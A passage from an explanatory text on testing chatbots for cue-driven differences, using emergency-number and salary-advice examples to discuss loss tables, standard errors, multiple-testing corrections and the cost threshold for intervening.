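This chatbot has inferred a legitimate feature and drops the inference when the user says "Boston", so its only fault is overconfidence. A developer who treated the difference as bias might make the chatbot ignore the wording and give everyone 911. As before, the table rates the harm of a wrong number at 10 and of having to read both numbers at 1, and it uses the earlier figures for who writes "ring".

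| Policy | Expected loss when a user writes "ring" | Average loss over all users |
|---|---|---|
| 999 alone for "ring", 911 alone for "call" | 2.3 | 0.58 |
| 911 alone for everyone | 7.7 | 1.00 |
| Both numbers for "ring", 911 alone for "call" | 1.0 | 0.48 |

It is better to keep the inference and hedge, which the developer can do by instructing the chatbot to include both numbers unless the user has stated a country. Ignoring the cue would be worse than leaving the overconfident chatbot as it was.

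For less urgent questions, the chatbot can ask the user for the missing fact. If someone wants to know when their tax return is due, it can ask which country they pay tax in. They can answer in one word, and a wrong date might mean a fine. A developer could also try to correct the model's probabilities. That would take longer than adding an instruction, but it would improve the model's answers to other questions that depend on the country.

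### Small differences and many tests

The differences in these cases are large compared with their standard errors, but many flagged differences aren't. Suppose the response rate is about 50% without a cue and 56% with it, based on 200 runs of each version. The standard error of the difference is 5 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −4 to 16 points, so the cue may have no effect. To detect a true difference of 5 points four times out of five, a tester would need about 1,600 runs of each version.

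Checking whether a stated feature cancels a cue requires even more runs, because it compares two differences. With rates near 50% and 200 runs in each of the four cells, the standard error of that comparison is about 7 points. If the effect of a cue falls from 12 points to 4 after the user states the feature, the tester can't be confident that it has really fallen.

Extra runs of one prompt also show only how the model treats that prompt. To draw a conclusion about emergencies in general, a tester should spread the runs over prompts about fires, gas leaks and car accidents, and base the standard error on how much the effect varies between prompts.

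Testing many differences also produces false alarms. Suppose a company tests 66 tasks, as many as in the OpenAI study, and flags any difference that chance would produce less than 5% of the time. Even if names had no effect, it should expect to flag about three tasks, and it would have a 97% chance of flagging at least one if the tests were independent. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. This prevents most false alarms, but with 200 runs per version and rates near 50%, it raises the difference needed for a flag from about 10 percentage points to about 17, so the company would miss more real effects.

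It could instead keep the lenient threshold for flagging, then retest the flagged tasks on held-out variants. If all three flags were due to chance, each would have only a 5% chance of recurring. The retest also estimates effect sizes more fairly, because the largest of 66 differences is likely to be large partly by luck.

### What a wrong verdict costs

How sure a developer should be before intervening depends on what each mistake would cost. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, in which the developer suppresses a sensible inference, and M the cost of a miss, in which a real fault stays in place. Intervening has the lower expected cost when the probability of a fault is greater than

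F ÷ (F + M)

For the salary advice, F is tiny because a model that knows everything else that sets the pay loses almost nothing by ignoring the name. M is large because a woman who follows the advice may earn thousands of euros less every year. If M is 50 times F, the developer should intervene when the probability of a fault is above about 2%. Intervening would be reasonable after seeing only the first column of the salary table.

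For the emergency number, making the chatbot ignore the wording would raise the average loss by 0.52 per message. Suppose that leaving a real fault in place would raise it by half as much, perhaps because the chatbot would give 999 to some Australians, whose emergency number is 000. The developer should then intervene only if a fault is more than two-thirds likely. The right decision can therefore differ between two differences with equally strong statistical evidence.

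The developer pays for extra testing and hears complaints about long answers, while the engineer who asked for too little may never find out that someone else got a higher figure. A developer that considers only the effects on itself will therefore demand too much evidence before it changes the salary advice.
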